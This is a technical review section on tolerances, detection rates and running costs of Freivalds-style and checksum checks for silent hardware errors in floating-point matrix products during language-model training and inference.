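Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, measured these harmless residuals on NVIDIA workstation GPUs. They used Gaussian check vectors, computed the check in float32, and divided the largest entry of the residual by the largest entry of Cr. For square matrices from 2,048 to 16,384 on a side, the relative residual for correct products was about 0.0002 in float16 and between 0.0015 and 0.0018 in bfloat16 and FP8, and it varied little with matrix size.

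One GPU returned identical bits every time it repeated a product, and a second card of the same model returned the same bits. A reproducible product can still fail a test for equality, because the multiplication and the check round at different points.

Rounding also makes results differ between machines and software versions. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for verifying neural networks despite rounding, attributes this to changes in summation order, scheduling, and which operations the software merges. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposal for specifying what matrix routines must guarantee, compared float32 products from an AMD and an NVIDIA data-centre GPU with a float64 reference. For random 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, the entries from both GPUs were off by about 0.0002 on average and by up to about 0.005. These errors are tiny compared with a typical entry of about 128, but an exact comparison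 would reject both results.

### The classical rule

Smith, van de Geijn and colleagues (2015), in *Towards ABFT for BLIS GEMM*, which adds checksums to a fast matrix library, give the usual rule for setting the tolerance. The program reports an error if

‖Cw − A(Bw)‖ > Ku × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖,

where w is the check vector. For a vector, ‖ ‖ means the largest magnitude of any entry. For a matrix, it means the largest total of magnitudes in any row. The number u is the precision of the format, taken here as the gap between 1 and the next larger number. Some authors use half of that gap. The rule assumes that the entries of w are no larger than about 1, and Turmon and colleagues also divide by ‖w‖ so that it works for other vectors.

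The factor Ku comes from adding up worst cases. Each rounding can change a result by a factor of up to 1 + u, so K roundings in a row can change it by up to (1 + u)ᴷ. This is close to 1 + Ku as long as Ku is small, and the textbook bound behind the rule requires Ku to be at most 0.01. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) works out Ku for K = 4,096, a common width in language models. The last column below follows from the same values of u:

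| Format | u | Ku at K = 4,096 | Longest sum with Ku ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.00000012 | 0.0005 | 83,886 products |
| float16 | 0.00098 | 4 | 10 products |
| bfloat16 | 0.0078 | 32 | 1 product |

The rule is valid in float32 but not in the shorter formats that models normally use. Defining u as half the gap would halve Ku, but Ku would still be far above 0.01 in float16 and bfloat16. In bfloat16, 4,096 worst-case roundings could multiply a result by about 70 trillion, so the bound is too loose to help estimate real errors.

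That paper used the rule in bfloat16 anyway, and the rule raised false alarms on machines that had passed production tests. It raised none in float32. The paper does not explain the false alarms, which are puzzling. With its all-ones check vector, neither side of a correct check should be much larger than ‖A‖ × ‖B‖, so the difference between them should never exceed a tolerance of 32 times that amount. In any case, a tolerance that large would be useless, because it would accept all but enormous errors.

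Even where the rule is valid, it sets a very loose tolerance. Take two 1,024 × 1,024 float32 matrices with random entries between −1 and 1. A typical entry of their product has a magnitude of about 11, but the rule sets the tolerance at about 36. A fault could triple a typical entry and the check would still pass.

### Average instead of worst-case rounding

Turmon and colleagues warned in 2003 that worst-case bounds set tolerances too high, so that checks miss faults. Rounding errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so their total normally grows more like the square root of K than like K. Turmon and colleagues therefore use the classical bound only to learn how rounding scales with the sizes of A and B, then drop the factor K and choose the remaining constant by experiment. Le Fèvre and colleagues use a similar rule with a constant of 10, which they call arbitrary.

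*V-ABFT* points out that modern AI chips multiply numbers in a short format, add the products in float32, and round to the short format once at the end. The long sum therefore contributes only float32-sized errors, and the final rounding dominates whatever the value of K. This explains why Alpay and Başaran's residuals hardly changed with the size of the matrix. The classical rule fails in bfloat16 partly because it assumes that the chip rounds every step of the sum to bfloat16. If chips did work that way, replacing K with its square root would not be enough, since √K × u would still be 0.5 at K = 4,096.

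### Approximate checkers over the real numbers

The theory of checking had to change as well. Ar, Blum, Codenotti and colleagues (1993), in *Checking approximate computations over the reals*, made the first systematic study of checkers for approximate answers. They describe two main obstacles:

- **Sensitivity to the input.** In some problems, a slight change in the input changes the correct answer a lot. A program can then be far from the exact answer without having made any serious mistake, and a checker has to allow for this.
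- **No perfectly uniform random numbers.** Modulo a prime, adding a fixed number to a uniformly random one gives another uniformly random number. Many exact checkers use this to disguise the input before they run the program again. The real numbers have no such distribution, because adding 5 to a random real number shifts the whole distribution by 5.

Ar and colleagues get around the lack of uniform numbers by testing the program on inputs drawn from similar but not identical distributions. They also use the fact that sums of many independent random numbers vary relatively little. Their methods cover matrix multiplication, matrix inversion, determinants and systems of linear equations. Freivalds' check never reruns the program, so it doesn't have to disguise inputs, but it still needs a limit on the size of the error it may accept.

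### Gaussian check vectors

Ji and colleagues worked out how the chance of missing an error depends on its size. They draw each entry of the check vector r from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (The shorter method of using powers of one random number does not suit floating point, because high powers soon become too large or too small to store.)

Let D = C − AB be the error matrix again. Entry i of Dr is dᵢ₁r₁ + dᵢ₂r₂ + …, a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers. It is therefore Gaussian too, with mean 0 and standard deviation

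σᵢ = √(dᵢ₁² + dᵢ₂² + …).

If the check accepts residuals up to ε, it misses the error only when every entry of Dr is between −ε and ε. This can be no more likely than for a single entry, so Ji and colleagues take the row with the largest standard deviation, σ. The probability p of missing the error then satisfies

p ≤ 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is less than x. When σ is much larger than ε, the right-hand side is about 0.8 × ε/σ. With k independent check vectors, the bound becomes pᵏ:

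| Size of the error (σ) | Bound for one round | Bound for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| half of ε | 95% | 63% |
| equal to ε | 68% | 2.2% |
| 10 times ε | 8% | 1 in 97 billion |
| 100 times ε | 0.8% | about 1 in 10²¹ |

The Gaussian bound falls below one half, the limit for 0/1 vectors in exact arithmetic, only when σ is at least about 1.5 times ε. One round can still miss an error ten times larger than ε, because a Gaussian entry can be close to zero and shrink the error it multiplies.

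The theorem does not cover false alarms. Each extra round gives ordinary rounding error, as well as a fault, another chance to exceed ε, so a designer who runs ten rounds may need a larger ε. Ji and colleagues expect p to be very small because they set ε close to the machine precision, 2⁻²³ in float32. In practice ε has to cover all the rounding in both the product and the check. For bfloat16 products, Alpay and Başaran measured this rounding at more than 0.1% of the largest entry, which is thousands of times more than 2⁻²³.

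### A tolerance from means and variances

*V-ABFT* calculates a separate tolerance for each row of the product from the numbers in A and B. It uses the all-ones check vector. Each product a × b appears on both sides of the comparison, but rounding affects it slightly differently on each. The method treats every entry as the average of its row plus a random deviation, and then estimates how much these rounding differences add up to. For one row of A, the tolerance is

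T = e × [N|μ| × Σₖ|μₖ| + 2.5√(Nμ² × Σₖσₖ² + N²σ² × Σₖμₖ²) + 2.5√N × σ × √(Σₖσₖ²)].

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that row of A, μₖ and σₖ are those of row k of B, which has N entries, and e is the largest relative rounding difference measured on the hardware. The part before the first square root covers rounding differences that add up in the same direction. The other two parts cover random deviations, which partly cancel, so these parts grow more slowly. If the entries average zero, only the last part remains.

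To save time, the method estimates each variance with an upper bound, (max − mean) × (mean − min), instead of computing it exactly. This estimate is conservative. For numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, it gives 1, while the true variance is 1/3.

The table compares three tolerances for the 1,024 × 1,024 float32 matrices described earlier. The measured rounding difference was 0.000157. A-ABFT is an earlier method, from 2014, that estimates the rounding error of each sum of products separately. The figure for the classical rule is a calculation from its formula, and the other two come from the paper:

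| Method | Tolerance | Multiple of the measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classical rule | about 36 | about 230,000 |
| A-ABFT | 0.0503 | 321 |
| *V-ABFT* | 0.00119 | 8 |

In float32 and float64, the new tolerance was 7 to 20 times the measured difference at all matrix sizes tested, a big improvement on the older methods. In bfloat16 it was 48 to 158 times the difference, and the ratio grew with matrix size.

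In the bfloat16 test, with 1,024 × 1,024 matrices and entries between 0 and 1, the measured difference was 18.3 and the tolerance was 2,270. A typical output in that test is about 256, so a fault could add about nine times the correct value to one output and still pass. The tolerance is less than 1% of the row's total, but each output is only about a thousandth of that total. Matrices with only positive entries are an unfavourable case, since positive and negative numbers would partly cancel in the total and give a smaller tolerance.

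The factor of 2.5 should cover about 99% of cases if the deviations are Gaussian. On its own, it would still give about ten false alarms in a product with 1,000 rows. But the paper reports none in 100,000 trials per configuration, so the other safety margins in the formula must be preventing many false alarms, though they also cause the check to miss some faults.

The method depends on measuring e correctly for each type of chip. The paper recommends 0.008 for bfloat16 and 0.001 for float16 on NVIDIA's H100, about twice the rounding error of a single output. One line of the paper gives 0.001 for bfloat16, which conflicts with its measurements. In float32, e stays roughly constant on a CPU but grows with √N on the GPU. For FP8 inputs, e depends on the output format, so FP8 products written out in float16 need the same e as float16 products. Alpay and Başaran's FP8 residuals were closer to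 those of bfloat16, possibly because their software used a different output format.

### A bound on the size of each output

*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* proposes a check that has no residual at all. Each entry of C combines a row aᵢ of A with a column bⱼ of B. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result in linear algebra, limits its size:

|cᵢⱼ| ≤ ‖aᵢ‖₂ × ‖bⱼ‖₂,

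where ‖ ‖₂ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To avoid storing a limit for every output, the paper multiplies the longest row length by the longest column length and uses the result as one limit for the whole matrix. Any output above it triggers an alarm. The column lengths depend only on the weights, so a program can compute them in advance.

The paper sets no separate tolerance for rounding, yet the check raised no false alarms in fault-free runs of four language models in bfloat16. This is unsurprising because the limit is usually far above the real outputs. An output reaches the limit only if the row and column multiplied to produce it are proportional. For random entries that average zero, the limit is about √K times the size of a typical output, or 64 times at K = 4,096.

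The Cauchy-Schwarz check can only catch outputs that are too large in magnitude. If a fault turns an output into zero or reverses its sign, the result still satisfies the inequality. This is a significant weakness, since about half of the corrupted values in Tung and colleagues' simulated GPU defects were zeros. The tests of the bound flipped bits in outputs, so they do not show how well it would work against faults that produce zeros.

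In those tests, the bound worked almost as well as *V-ABFT* on the ordinary linear layers of language models. The paper suggests that the variance-based tolerance may be similarly loose there. The bound did much worse on a router gate, a small layer with only eight outputs that decides which parts of a "mixture of experts" model process each token. For entries that average zero, the variance-based tolerance scales with √N, where N is the number of outputs, so it is about 23 times smaller with eight outputs than with 4,096. The Cauchy-Schwarz limit does not shrink this way.

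### Checking in a wider format

If the final rounding causes most of the residual, a program can check the product before that rounding. *V-ABFT* describes comparing the sums while the results are still in float32 inside the chip, which lowers e from about 0.001 to about 0.000001 for float16 outputs. In the bfloat16 example with entries between 0 and 1, the same e would lower the tolerance from 2,270 to about 0.3, so the check could detect an error of about one part in a thousand in a single output.

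This is the most effective of the remedies described here, but the check has to run inside the matrix multiplication routine, so an operator cannot simply add it to an existing library. It also leaves the final rounding and the stored output unchecked, much as an integer check leaves out requantisation.

Using a wider format only for the check helps less. Khosla converts A, B and the stored bfloat16 product C to float64 and does all the sums of the check in that format. This removes almost all the rounding error in the check itself, but not the error introduced when the chip rounded C to bfloat16.

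Khosla also shows that the choice of scale matters. For row i, his check calculates

|(Ce)ᵢ − (A(Be))ᵢ| / (|A|(|B|e))ᵢ,

where e is now the all-ones vector, and |A| and |B| are the matrices with every entry made positive. An earlier version added up the whole product and divided by that total. Positive and negative entries sometimes cancelled almost completely, which made the divisor tiny and the result huge: the largest harmless residual was 389 times the median. With only positive terms in the divisor, this cannot happen. Khosla then sets the tolerance from the measured distribution of harmless residuals instead of deriving it from a formula. *TAO* combines the two approaches, using both worst-case bounds and percentiles of measured errors.

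A measured tolerance applies only to the setup that produced it. Khosla's software has two versions of the check, one adding in float32 and one in float64, and he has not yet reconciled their different results. Alpay and Başaran set their tolerance at three times the largest harmless residual and repeat the measurement on each device. On a consumer GPU, the harmless residuals were 8% to 26% larger than on their first card, well within that margin.

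### Errors smaller than the tolerance

Freivalds' check loses the guarantee it has in exact arithmetic when it uses a tolerance. Rounding alone may cause a rejection, and an acceptance is evidence only against errors above a certain size. Running more rounds or choosing check vectors from a larger set does not restore the guarantee.

Alpay and Başaran claim that k rounds miss an error above the tolerance with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. Their argument shows that the residual is very unlikely to be exactly zero, but the check detects an error only if the residual exceeds the tolerance, which is a stronger condition. Ji and colleagues' formula gives a weaker guarantee for errors only slightly above the tolerance. The float32 tests in *Kernel Contracts* show a similar transition zone. The check missed all single-entry errors up to half the tolerance and caught all those of at least 1.5 times the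 tolerance.

The size of the errors a check can miss depends strongly on the number format. In one of Alpay and Başaran's tests, the check detected a bit flip in a float16 product because the flip raised the relative residual to 0.0020, well above the float16 tolerance of 0.0006. For bfloat16, the same method would set the tolerance at about 0.005, and a residual of 0.0020 would pass. For another GPU, they estimate that an error of up to 0.1% of the output could go unnoticed in float16 and up to 0.5% in FP8.

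Many errors of that size are harmless, since a model already tolerates similar rounding errors. But rounding spreads small errors over all the outputs, while a fault can concentrate the whole permitted error in one output. According to the paper on Cauchy-Schwarz bounds, an error too small for the check to detect can still spread through later layers, or stay in the key-value cache and affect the tokens that follow. A small change in a router gate can send a token to a different expert.

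## What the checks catch and miss in fault experiments

Several teams have measured how many errors slip under a tolerance. Most used the all-ones vector instead of a random one, and all but one simulated the faults. The experiments also differ in number format and in where the errors occur:

| Experiment | Check vector | Format | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla | all ones | bfloat16 | random flips in the outputs of one product |
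| *V-ABFT* | all ones | bfloat16 | single flips, one bit position at a time |
| *Kernel Contracts* | random, 20 rounds | float32 | one wrong output of a chosen size |
| *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* | all ones | float32 | real hardware defects |
| *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* | all ones | bfloat16 | 1 to 256 flips in a running model |
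| Huang and colleagues | all ones | float16 | random flips in a running model |
| Xie and colleagues | all ones | int8 | random flips in int32 outputs of a running model |

In floating point, a single wrong output escapes detection mainly because rounding errors in the other outputs mask it. These errors add about the same amount of noise to the check for any vector whose entries all have the same magnitude, so the all-ones results are a fair guide to how a random vector of plus and minus ones would perform.

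### Bit flips in bfloat16 products

To set his tolerance, Khosla multiplied 20,000 pairs of random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on one NVIDIA T4 GPU without injecting faults, which gave about 80 million row residuals. He wanted at most one false alarm per million products. Each product has 4,096 rows, so a correct row may exceed the tolerance only about once in four billion rows, which is too rare to measure directly from 80 million residuals. He therefore fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for rare extremes, to the largest 1% of the residuals and extended it to that probability. A second fit, to the largest 0.1%, gave a tolerance only 6% higher.

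The tolerance was 3.14 millionths of the sum used as the divisor for each residual. For these matrices, that corresponds to an error of about 13 in a single output, while a typical output is about 21. The claimed false-alarm rate is doubtful because the largest residual in an earlier run of 2,000 correct products was 3.25 millionths, so at least one of them would have triggered an alarm.

He then flipped random bits in the product C and counted how many of 200 samples the check caught:

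| Bits flipped | One flip | Two flips | Four flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 156 | 189 | 200 |
| upper four exponent bits | 166 | 193 | 200 |
| lower four exponent bits | 138 | 179 | 196 |
| upper four mantissa bits | 10 | 17 | 24 |
| lower three mantissa bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check caught 304 of the 400 single exponent flips (76%), which fell short of the 90% target Khosla had set before collecting any data. It also missed all 600 samples with low-mantissa flips.

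The size of each error explains most of this pattern. Flipping the sign of an output changes it by twice its magnitude, so the error exceeds 13 whenever that magnitude is above about 6.6, as it is for roughly three outputs in four. A low-mantissa flip changes an output by at most about 3%, which is less than 4 even for the largest outputs in such a product.

The missed flips in the upper exponent bits are more surprising. Every number with a magnitude of 2 or more has a 1 in its highest exponent bit. Flipping that bit to 0 makes the number practically zero, so an output of 21 changes by only 21, which can be hard to detect. Most stored weights have magnitudes below 2, so the bit starts at 0 and flipping it makes the value enormous and easy to detect.

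Khosla also reports a result he could not explain. In the samples with low-mantissa flips, the largest residuals had the same minimum, median and maximum to four digits, whether he flipped one, two or four bits. The largest residual in each sample probably came from ordinary rounding in a row the flips had not affected, and the flips were too small to produce a larger one, so the check kept returning the value for an undamaged product.

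### Matrix size and bit position

The check caught 79%, 75%, 73%, 81% and 77% of single sign flips at contraction lengths K of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 respectively. These rates show no trend, although Khosla had expected errors to be harder to detect in longer sums. The outputs and their rounding errors both grow in proportion to √K, so a flipped sign stands out from the rounding just as clearly in a longer sum.

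He kept N, the number of outputs per row, at 4,096 in these tests. The rounding errors of all N outputs add up in the row's residual, so a longer row should hide a single flip better. Tests in *V-ABFT* support this. With K at 4,096, lengthening the rows from 256 to 4,096 outputs cut detection of flips in one middle exponent bit from 40% to zero. Detection of flips in that bit also fell from 73% to 40% when K alone rose from 1,024 to 4,096, so the finding for sign flips may not hold for every exponent bit.

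*V-ABFT* reports detecting 100% of flips in the upper four exponent bits, a much better result than Khosla's. For the lowest exponent bit, detection ranged from 0% to 20%, depending on the distribution of the matrix entries. The difference for the upper bits probably comes from which flips *V-ABFT* counted. In one of its tests, every output is close to 1,024, and the results are blank for exactly the two exponent bits that are 1 in all such numbers. This suggests that the reported rates cover only flips from 0 to 1, although the paper reports injecting both kinds. Flips from 0 to 1 in an exponent make a number larger, so they are easier to catch than flips that shrink it to nearly zero.

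### Detections lost in the software

Khosla withdrew two earlier findings because his own software had caused them. One was that the all-ones vector could not reveal sign or mantissa flips. The software had produced this result by comparing a single total instead of row sums. The single total also caught only 179 of 400 single exponent flips.

The other mistake involved exponent flips so large that the residual had no finite value. The program only tested whether the residual exceeded the tolerance, and this test returned false for these samples, so the most obvious errors passed. As a result, the program missed up to 14 detections per 100 samples, and four flips appeared harder to catch than two. Khosla calls these residuals infinite, but under the floating-point standard infinity exceeds any finite tolerance. A greater-than comparison with NaN is always false, so NaN is the likelier cause.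 The corrected program also raises an alarm for any non-finite residual.

### Random vectors and errors of a chosen size

The clearest measurements with random check vectors are in Veit's *Kernel Contracts*. Veit changed one output of a float32 product by a set multiple of the tolerance and repeated each test 40 times on an Apple, an AMD and an NVIDIA chip. On all three, the check missed errors of up to half the tolerance and caught those of at least 1.5 times the tolerance. When the error equalled the tolerance, the check caught 60% of errors on the Apple chip and 82% on the other two, or about 50% on those two with larger matrices.

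Each test used 20 rounds, but the extra rounds did not help detect errors of half the tolerance or less. The same software raised no false alarms on 500 correct products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, each checked with 40 rounds.

These percentages depend on the size of the error relative to the tolerance, so they don't measure the share of real faults the check would catch, which depends on how large the errors from faulty hardware are.

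### Checksums on defective machines

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* tested a checksum on hardware that was actually faulty. The Harvard and Amazon team obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they silently corrupted data. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using a compiler that fixed the order of every operation. With the order fixed, healthy machines produce bit-identical results, so any difference was a hardware error.

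In bfloat16, before a checksum was added, 12 of the 15 machines produced wrong values. On the worst of these, an average of 2.9% of the attention layers' output values were wrong, compared with less than one in 100 trillion on the least affected. The errors came in bursts, and on several machines some values were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

The checksum test used float32 instead of bfloat16, since the classical tolerance is valid in float32, and checked every linear layer with the all-ones vector. The checksum raised frequent alarms on one machine, Node 14, and few or none on the other 14 machines. The paper does not report how many errors the machines made in float32, so these results do not give a detection rate. Node 14 had made very few errors in bfloat16, so a defect can evidently behave quite differently in the two formats.

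The paper offers three possible explanations, and the experiment cannot tell them apart:

- **The errors were too small for the tolerance.** This is plausible, because for matrices like Khosla's the classical tolerance would accept an error of about 2,000 in an output of 21, even in float32. The paper's own estimate is less convincing. It multiplies the share of wrong values on Node 10, 0.48%, by the worst observed error factor, 1,120, and concludes that a row sum would change by a factor of about five if all the errors fell in one row. But 0.48% of the outputs is some 80,000 values, enough to fill almost 20 rows, so the worst case could be far larger.
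- **The checksum made the errors rarer.** Some defects appear only when a chip is working hard, and the extra steps of the check left the chip less fully used.
- **The errors occurred outside the matrix products.** No check of a product can detect these, whatever its vector or tolerance.

If the first explanation is correct, a tighter tolerance would help. If the third is correct, Freivalds' check would do no better on these machines than the checksum did.

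### The harm done by undetected errors

Missed errors matter less if the model's answers stay the same. Huang and colleagues found that a random bit flip usually does little damage. Averaged over their three language models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and by about 5 points on tasks where the model writes a longer answer.

The harm behind these averages varied widely by location. A transformer, the usual design for language models, is a stack of similar blocks. Flips in the last three or four blocks did more harm than earlier ones because few layers remained to dampen the error. Within the last block, the most sensitive part was the down-projection, the layer that turns a long vector back into a shorter one. Flips there lowered accuracy on BoolQ from 82–85% to 72–77%. The key-value cache was less sensitive overall, but flips in one layer's cache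 cut Phi-3.5-mini's score on a science exam from 85% to 73%, while flips in the previous layer's cache cut it only to 82.5%.

The timing of a flip also mattered. In one maths problem, flips during most steps of the answer made no difference, but flips at two steps lowered accuracy by up to 10%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model was producing important tokens at those steps, such as the numbers in a calculation.

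Xie and colleagues flipped high bits in the int32 outputs of int8 products in two other models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, and found the same kinds of layers to be sensitive. Errors did the most harm in the down-projection and in the layer that produces the output of attention. Huang and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the layers shrinking their vectors, which concentrates an error in fewer numbers. Xie and colleagues attribute it to the normalisation step that follows both layers. Xie's explanation fits better, since the attention output layer does not shrink its vector.

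Normalisation can spread one error to a whole vector. A common version divides each entry by the vector's root mean square. The vector (1, −1, 1, −1) has a root mean square of 1, so it stays the same. If a fault turns the first entry into 1,001, the root mean square rises to about 500, and dividing by it shrinks the three correct entries almost to zero, giving roughly (2, −0.002, 0.002, −0.002).

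*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* measures both whether faults go undetected and whether they change the generated text. The experiments ran four language models in bfloat16 on maths and reading questions, flipped between 1 and 256 bits in a small block of one layer's output, and compared the text with that of a fault-free run. Most faults left the text unchanged. Some changed it without triggering either of the two checks, including flips in the low mantissa bits, a kind that Khosla's check never caught. Fewer faults changed the text when the model recomputed its intermediate results at every step instead of keeping them in the key-value cache. The study counts any change in wording as corruption, so some of the altered answers may still have been right.

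*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* also shows that the number of errors poorly predicts the harm. Node 6 corrupted only about two values in a billion in the attention layers. Yet when the team used it to fine-tune another model on six question-answering tasks, the model scored 0% on two of them because the fine-tuning had ruined its weights. Node 11 had a far higher error rate but produced models about as accurate as those from a healthy machine. In training, an error can alter the weights and so affect later steps. Inference doesn't update the weights, but a corrupted key-value cache has a similar, shorter-lived effect.

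### Checks that ignore harmless errors

Some designers reduce the computation needed for checks by protecting only the sensitive parts of a model. Huang and colleagues put checksums on the layers that shorten a vector or keep its length the same, which account for about 31% of the arithmetic in matrix products. Across four tasks and three models, this prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults. Part of the remaining loss presumably comes from the unprotected layers.

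Other methods check every product but act only on errors that seem large enough to matter. An early example is ApproxABFT, which Xue and colleagues published in 2023 for image transformers. Xie and colleagues describe it as using the single-number checksum and ignoring small differences. According to Khosla's summary, the ApproxABFT paper reports less computation and better accuracy than with a strict checksum.

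Xie and colleagues object that a total does not show whether it comes from one large error or many small ones. An error of 1,000,000 in one output changes the total as much as errors of 1,000 in each of a thousand outputs. In their experiments, most layers tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did serious damage. Layers followed by normalisation tolerated only many small errors, and even a few large ones were harmful.

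Their own design, ReaLM, therefore estimates both the number and the size of the errors, and uses different limits for the two kinds of layer. It reduced the increase in perplexity caused by faults from 18.54 to 0.29. Khosla points out that these limits serve a different purpose from his tolerance. ReaLM checks exact integer products and ignores some errors only to avoid needless repairs. Its limits were chosen so that perplexity rises by no more than 0.3 and accuracy falls by no more than 0.5%.

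Those limits are reliable only if the faults used to set them resemble real ones. Xie and colleagues assume that error correction protects the memory and that permanent defects are easy to find, so they inject only brief, random errors in the arithmetic. But the 15 machines in the training study had permanent or recurring defects, and some had passed the provider's tests before they began to fail.

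### Random faults and chosen faults

The case for ignoring small errors depends on the average effect of random faults. If most positions in a model are insensitive, a random error will usually land in one of them, but an attacker can search for the sensitive ones. In the simulated attacks on Mistral-7B, a single bit flip chosen by a search method was usually enough to halve the model's exam score. An average loss of a few percentage points under random faults therefore does not limit the damage a chosen error can do.

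Known attacks on int8 weights mostly flip the top bit. Such large changes may well exceed a check's tolerance, provided that the check has a clean reference for the weights. But these attacks did not have to avoid a check. An attacker who must avoid one can flip lower bits instead, although RADAR's designers estimate that this takes more flips.

The experiments also provide the weakest evidence about flips in stored weights, which most published attacks use. Khosla, *Kernel Contracts* and *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* all put their errors into the finished product C and left the matrices A and B intact. Khosla states that his rates do not apply to faults in the operands, running sums, instructions or control flow. The closest measurement is of Facebook's integer checksum, but it used random weight flips and exact arithmetic.

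Random flips in outputs do not closely match the effects of broken hardware either. The gate-level simulation of GPU defects, for example, produced many zeros. Under Khosla's tolerance, a single output that turned to zero would escape detection nearly half the time. A row with 64 such outputs would typically be off by about 170, far above the limit of 13. His percentages may therefore understate how often the check catches defects that corrupt large blocks, and overstate how often it catches those that change only the last digits.

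No published experiment seems to test Freivalds' check against a bit-flip attack on a neural network. The simulated attacks on RADAR, HASHTAG and SANAI tested checks of stored weights, not of matrix products. Alpay and Başaran flipped a bit in a float16 product, but only to measure how sensitive their check was.

The gap matters more in floating point than in exact arithmetic. For exact integer products, Freivalds' lemma covers errors of any size, so an attack experiment would mainly test the implementation and the lemma's assumptions. Floating-point checks need a tolerance for rounding, which removes that guarantee for small errors. Chen and colleagues, who check attention results from an untrusted GPU, set their tolerance from the rounding errors measured in honest runs. Those measurements don't establish how much damage an attacker could do with errors of the same size.

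## The running cost of checking during inference

Freivalds' check can add a much larger share to a matrix product's running time than to its arithmetic. On square n × n matrices, k rounds add a fraction of 3k/n to the product's arithmetic, which is about 0.7% for n = 4,096 and ten rounds. When Veit timed this case in float32 on an NVIDIA H100, the check added 8.1% to the running time, about eleven times the arithmetic share.

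### Arithmetic and memory traffic

The gap arises because a GPU can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory. The chip uses each number it fetches many times in a large matrix product but only ten times in a check with ten vectors, so its multipliers are mostly idle during the check. Chen and colleagues give figures for another NVIDIA chip, the H20, which can do about 145 trillion operations per second but read at most 4 trillion bytes per second, or roughly 36 operations for each byte read. Multiplying a matrix of two-byte numbers by ten vectors requires only 10 operations per byte, so more than two thirds of the chip's arithmetic capacity would be unused.

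Veit measured the time that ten rounds add to a float32 product on three chips. The second column gives 3k/n for comparison:

| n | Share of arithmetic | Apple M5 | AMD MI300X | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.9% | 27.8% | 330% | 185% |
| 2,048 | 1.5% | 16.6% | 87.1% | 42.8% |
| 4,096 | 0.73% | 5.3% | 14.3% | 8.1% |
| 8,192 | 0.37% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| 16,384 | 0.18% | 0.92% | 1.25% | 1.06% |
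| 32,768 | 0.09% | not measured | 0.59% | 0.48% |

The Apple chip has the lowest overhead at every size it could run, probably because its matrix products are so slow that the check adds little time by comparison. Veit describes the overhead as falling in proportion to 1/n. That is roughly true for the larger matrices, but between n = 1,024 and n = 4,096 the H100's overhead falls by a factor of 23 instead of four. Fixed delays, such as the time to start each operation on the GPU, probably account for most of the overhead at the small sizes.

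These figures are for Veit's batched version of the check, which puts the ten check vectors side by side in one thin matrix. It reads each of the three large matrices from memory once, instead of once per round. The number of multiplications stays the same, but at n = 4,096 batching cuts the overhead on the H100 from 55% to 8%. Ten batched rounds take about as long as one and a half separate ones, so extra rounds add little time once the matrices are being read. Veit concludes that without batching the check takes longer than the product itself, but on the H100 this was true only up to n = 2,048.

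Low-precision formats increase the relative overhead. GPUs have special circuits that speed up large bfloat16 products, but the check's thin products benefit less from them. At n = 32,768, the overhead rises from 0.48% in float32 to 2.69% in bfloat16 on the H100, and from 0.59% to 1.55% on the MI300X. Veit estimates that on the H100, n would have to be about 131,000 for the bfloat16 overhead to fall below 1%. By the same scaling, the H100's bfloat16 overhead at n = 4,096 would be above 20%.

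Veit calls sizes of 16,384 and above "production" sizes, but they are large for inference. A square matrix of that size holds 268 million weights, more than three times as many as the Gemma-7B layer, and the test also multiplies it by 16,384 rows of input at once. For small matrices, Freivalds' check may take longer than direct computation, according to *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*. The paper's cryptographic system offers the check as an option, but every configuration evaluated had it turned off.

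### One token for one user

For an input with m rows and a weight matrix with K rows and N columns, k rounds add this fraction to the arithmetic:

k × (1/m + 1/N + 1/K).

The overhead of a check depends most on the smallest of the three dimensions, which during inference is usually m, the number of tokens. For the Gemma-7B layer, one round adds 0.14% to the computation with a 1,000-token prompt. With a single token it adds 100%, so a fresh check takes as much computation as recomputing the product.

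Batching requests from several users reduces the overhead of checking less than the formula suggests. With 32 tokens in a batch, one round adds only 3.2% to the arithmetic. But by the H20's figures, a bfloat16 product with fewer than about 36 rows spends most of its time fetching weights, so a separate check that fetches them again would take roughly as long as the product itself.

A precomputed check stores Ws in advance, which removes the 1/m term. One round on the Gemma layer then adds about 0.04% to the arithmetic, however many tokens there are. *Maverick* gives timings for a complete model, Qwen3-32B, which uses 257 weight matrices for each token. A remote server ran the model and the user's computer checked the results. Each verification took 8.5 milliseconds on a laptop without a separate GPU and 4.8 milliseconds on a desktop with one, although the desktop had fewer matrices to check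 because it ran some itself. The stored vectors and quantisation steps took 84 MB, compared with about 32 GB for the weights.

The network limited speed much more than the check did. The server had to send the laptop the output of every matrix product, about 13.8 MB per token. Sending this took 0.12 seconds on the test connection, which limited the laptop to about eight tokens per second. An operator who ran the checker next to the GPU would avoid the network but would still have to move the outputs to the checker.

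Maverick can also postpone the check until the end of an answer. It multiplies each token's inputs and outputs by a secret random number, adds up the results over all the tokens, and checks only the totals for each weight matrix. Postponing the check raised the laptop's speed by 6% to 7% after prompts of 2,048 tokens or more and made no difference after shorter ones. The gain was small because the check was already fast. Postponing it also means that users see the answer before the program has verified it.

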